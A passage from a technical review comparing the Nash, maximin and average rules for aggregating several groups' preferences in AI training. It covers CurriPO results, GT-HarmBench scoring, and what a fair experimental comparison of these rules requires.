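Mukobi and colleagues also reported a Nash score in their board game, but didn't use the Nash rule to choose anything. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) scores language models' choices in two-player games by the sum of the payoffs, the lower of the two payoffs, and the product of the players' gains over their own lowest payoffs (the Nash score). The three measures gave largely similar scores, so the main results use only the sum.

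The average and the Nash score differ in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose both get 3 if both swerve, both get 1 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. The total is 6 whether one or both swerve, so the average is the same. The Nash score, which is the product of the drivers' gains over the crash payoff of 1, is higher when both swerve (2 × 2 = 4) than when only one does (1 × 3 = 3). The worst-off driver also gets more when both swerve, 3 instead of 2.

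Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, report that their training method, CurriPO, had the highest Nash score in all 16 of their settings and the highest minimum in 15. However, they tested it on simulated robots rather than a language model, and the users don't share one policy. The "users" are scripted preferences for how fast a robot should move and, in some settings, how much energy it should use or how high it should be. CurriPO trains on one user's reward at a time, saves the resulting policy, and starts the next round from the saved policy that suits the next user best. At the end, each user receives the saved policy that their own reward model ranks highest.

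No user in the study has to give anything up for another, so the results can't show how the Nash rule would settle a conflict between users. The method also never maximizes the Nash product. It chooses whom to train for next by picking the worst-served user among those above a minimum level, which is closer to maximin.

The study does show that the choice of score can affect which method looks best. The following results are for 12 users, noise-free feedback and a two-legged running robot. Satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1, and the figures are averages over three runs:

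| Method | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training for each user, with a bonus for exploration | 0.388 | 0.192 | 0.002 |
| Inverse preference learning | 0.295 | 0.251 | 0.089 |
| CurriPO | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.348 |

Among the methods other than CurriPO, separate training has the highest average, while inverse preference learning, which learns a policy from preferences without fitting an explicit reward model, is best on the other two scores. Separate training leaves at least one user with almost no satisfaction, which lowers its geometric mean. This effect is weaker with more users. Cutting one user's satisfaction to a tenth lowers the geometric mean by 17 percent with 12 users but by only 2 percent with 100.

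Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For a one-legged robot with 12 users and noise-free feedback, separate training without the exploration bonus has a minimum of 0.012 and a geometric mean of 0.222. The average must then be at least 0.26, but the reported average is 0.250. The researchers may have combined the three runs differently for different scores. In most settings, CurriPO's lead is too large for these inconsistencies to overturn, but small differences between the other methods aren't reliable.

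### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test has to allow each rule the same KL divergence, which isn't the same as using the same penalty weight. Take the A/B/C example with a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time. The Nash objective counts gains from that policy, and all four objectives have the same penalty weight, β = 1:

| Objective | Policy (A, B, C) | KL divergence | Group 1 value | Group 2 value |
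|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 6%, 32%, 62% | 0.27 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Average | 72%, 26%, 2% | 0.42 | 8.73 | 0.59 |
| Sum | 88%, 12%, 0% | 0.73 | 9.52 | 0.24 |
| Sum of log gains (Nash) | 5%, 93%, 2% | 0.79 | 6.09 | 1.91 |

The average and the sum are the same rule, but group 2's value is more than twice as high under the average because the policy stays closer to the reference policy, which gives group 2 a value of 1.67. A researcher can avoid this misleading comparison by adjusting β separately for each rule until the KL divergences match, or by plotting every group's value against the KL divergence.

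The disagreement point also has to be stated for both training and scoring, because changing it can reverse the ranking of two policies. Always answering B has the largest product of gains when they are measured from zero, but it is ineligible when they are measured from the 50/25/25 reference policy.

Repeating the test with one group's rewards multiplied by ten would check scale invariance. If the Nash policy changes by more than training noise, the code probably contains a constant, a floor or a misplaced penalty. The repeat would also show whether the average or minimum objective did well only because of the original reward units.

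The judges should be independent of the training rewards, ideally people from each group who supplied none of the training data. Scoring with the training rewards could especially favour the Nash and maximin rules. A small group usually contributes fewer comparisons, so its reward model has more errors for the policy to exploit, and these two rules often give such a group more weight than the average does. The policy trained under each rule should also score highest on that rule's objective before anyone interprets the human ratings. If it doesn't, the optimization has failed, and the ratings are weak evidence about the rule.

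Even a careful test cannot distinguish the three rules if it uses two groups whose rewards have equal variance and a small KL budget, because the problem is then symmetric and all three rules give the same policy. The rules would give different policies with three groups, two of which share most of their preferences, as the small-step solution in the previous section showed.

The studies with a Nash score or a direct comparison of rules meet the conditions as follows:

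| Study | Use of the Nash rule | Alternatives compared | Equal KL limit | Zero point | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | selects a statement | average, minimum | yes | not described | yes, participants |
| Blair and Larson, toy test | selects a lottery | total utility, uniform lottery | no language model | zero probability | no |
| Srewa and colleagues | none | average, minimum, APPA | no | not applicable | no |
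| Kim and Choi | scores results | other training methods | not applicable | zero satisfaction | yes, hidden utilities |
| *GT-HarmBench* | scores choices | sum, lower payoff | not applicable | lowest payoff | yes, fixed payoffs |

None of these studies appears to have repeated its comparison with one group's rewards in different units.

The easiest useful experiment would be a larger version of the one from 2022. A researcher could draw many responses to each prompt from an existing model, score them with separate group rewards, and use each rule to select one, before and after rescaling the rewards. The same limit on KL divergence would then apply to every rule, and no model would need retraining. Human judges would only rate responses to prompts on which the rules disagree, which would greatly reduce the number of ratings. But this would test only the version of the Nash rule that takes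 the product for each response. Testing trades between prompts, which are the main attraction of the whole-policy objective, would require choosing responses to many prompts jointly or training a model.
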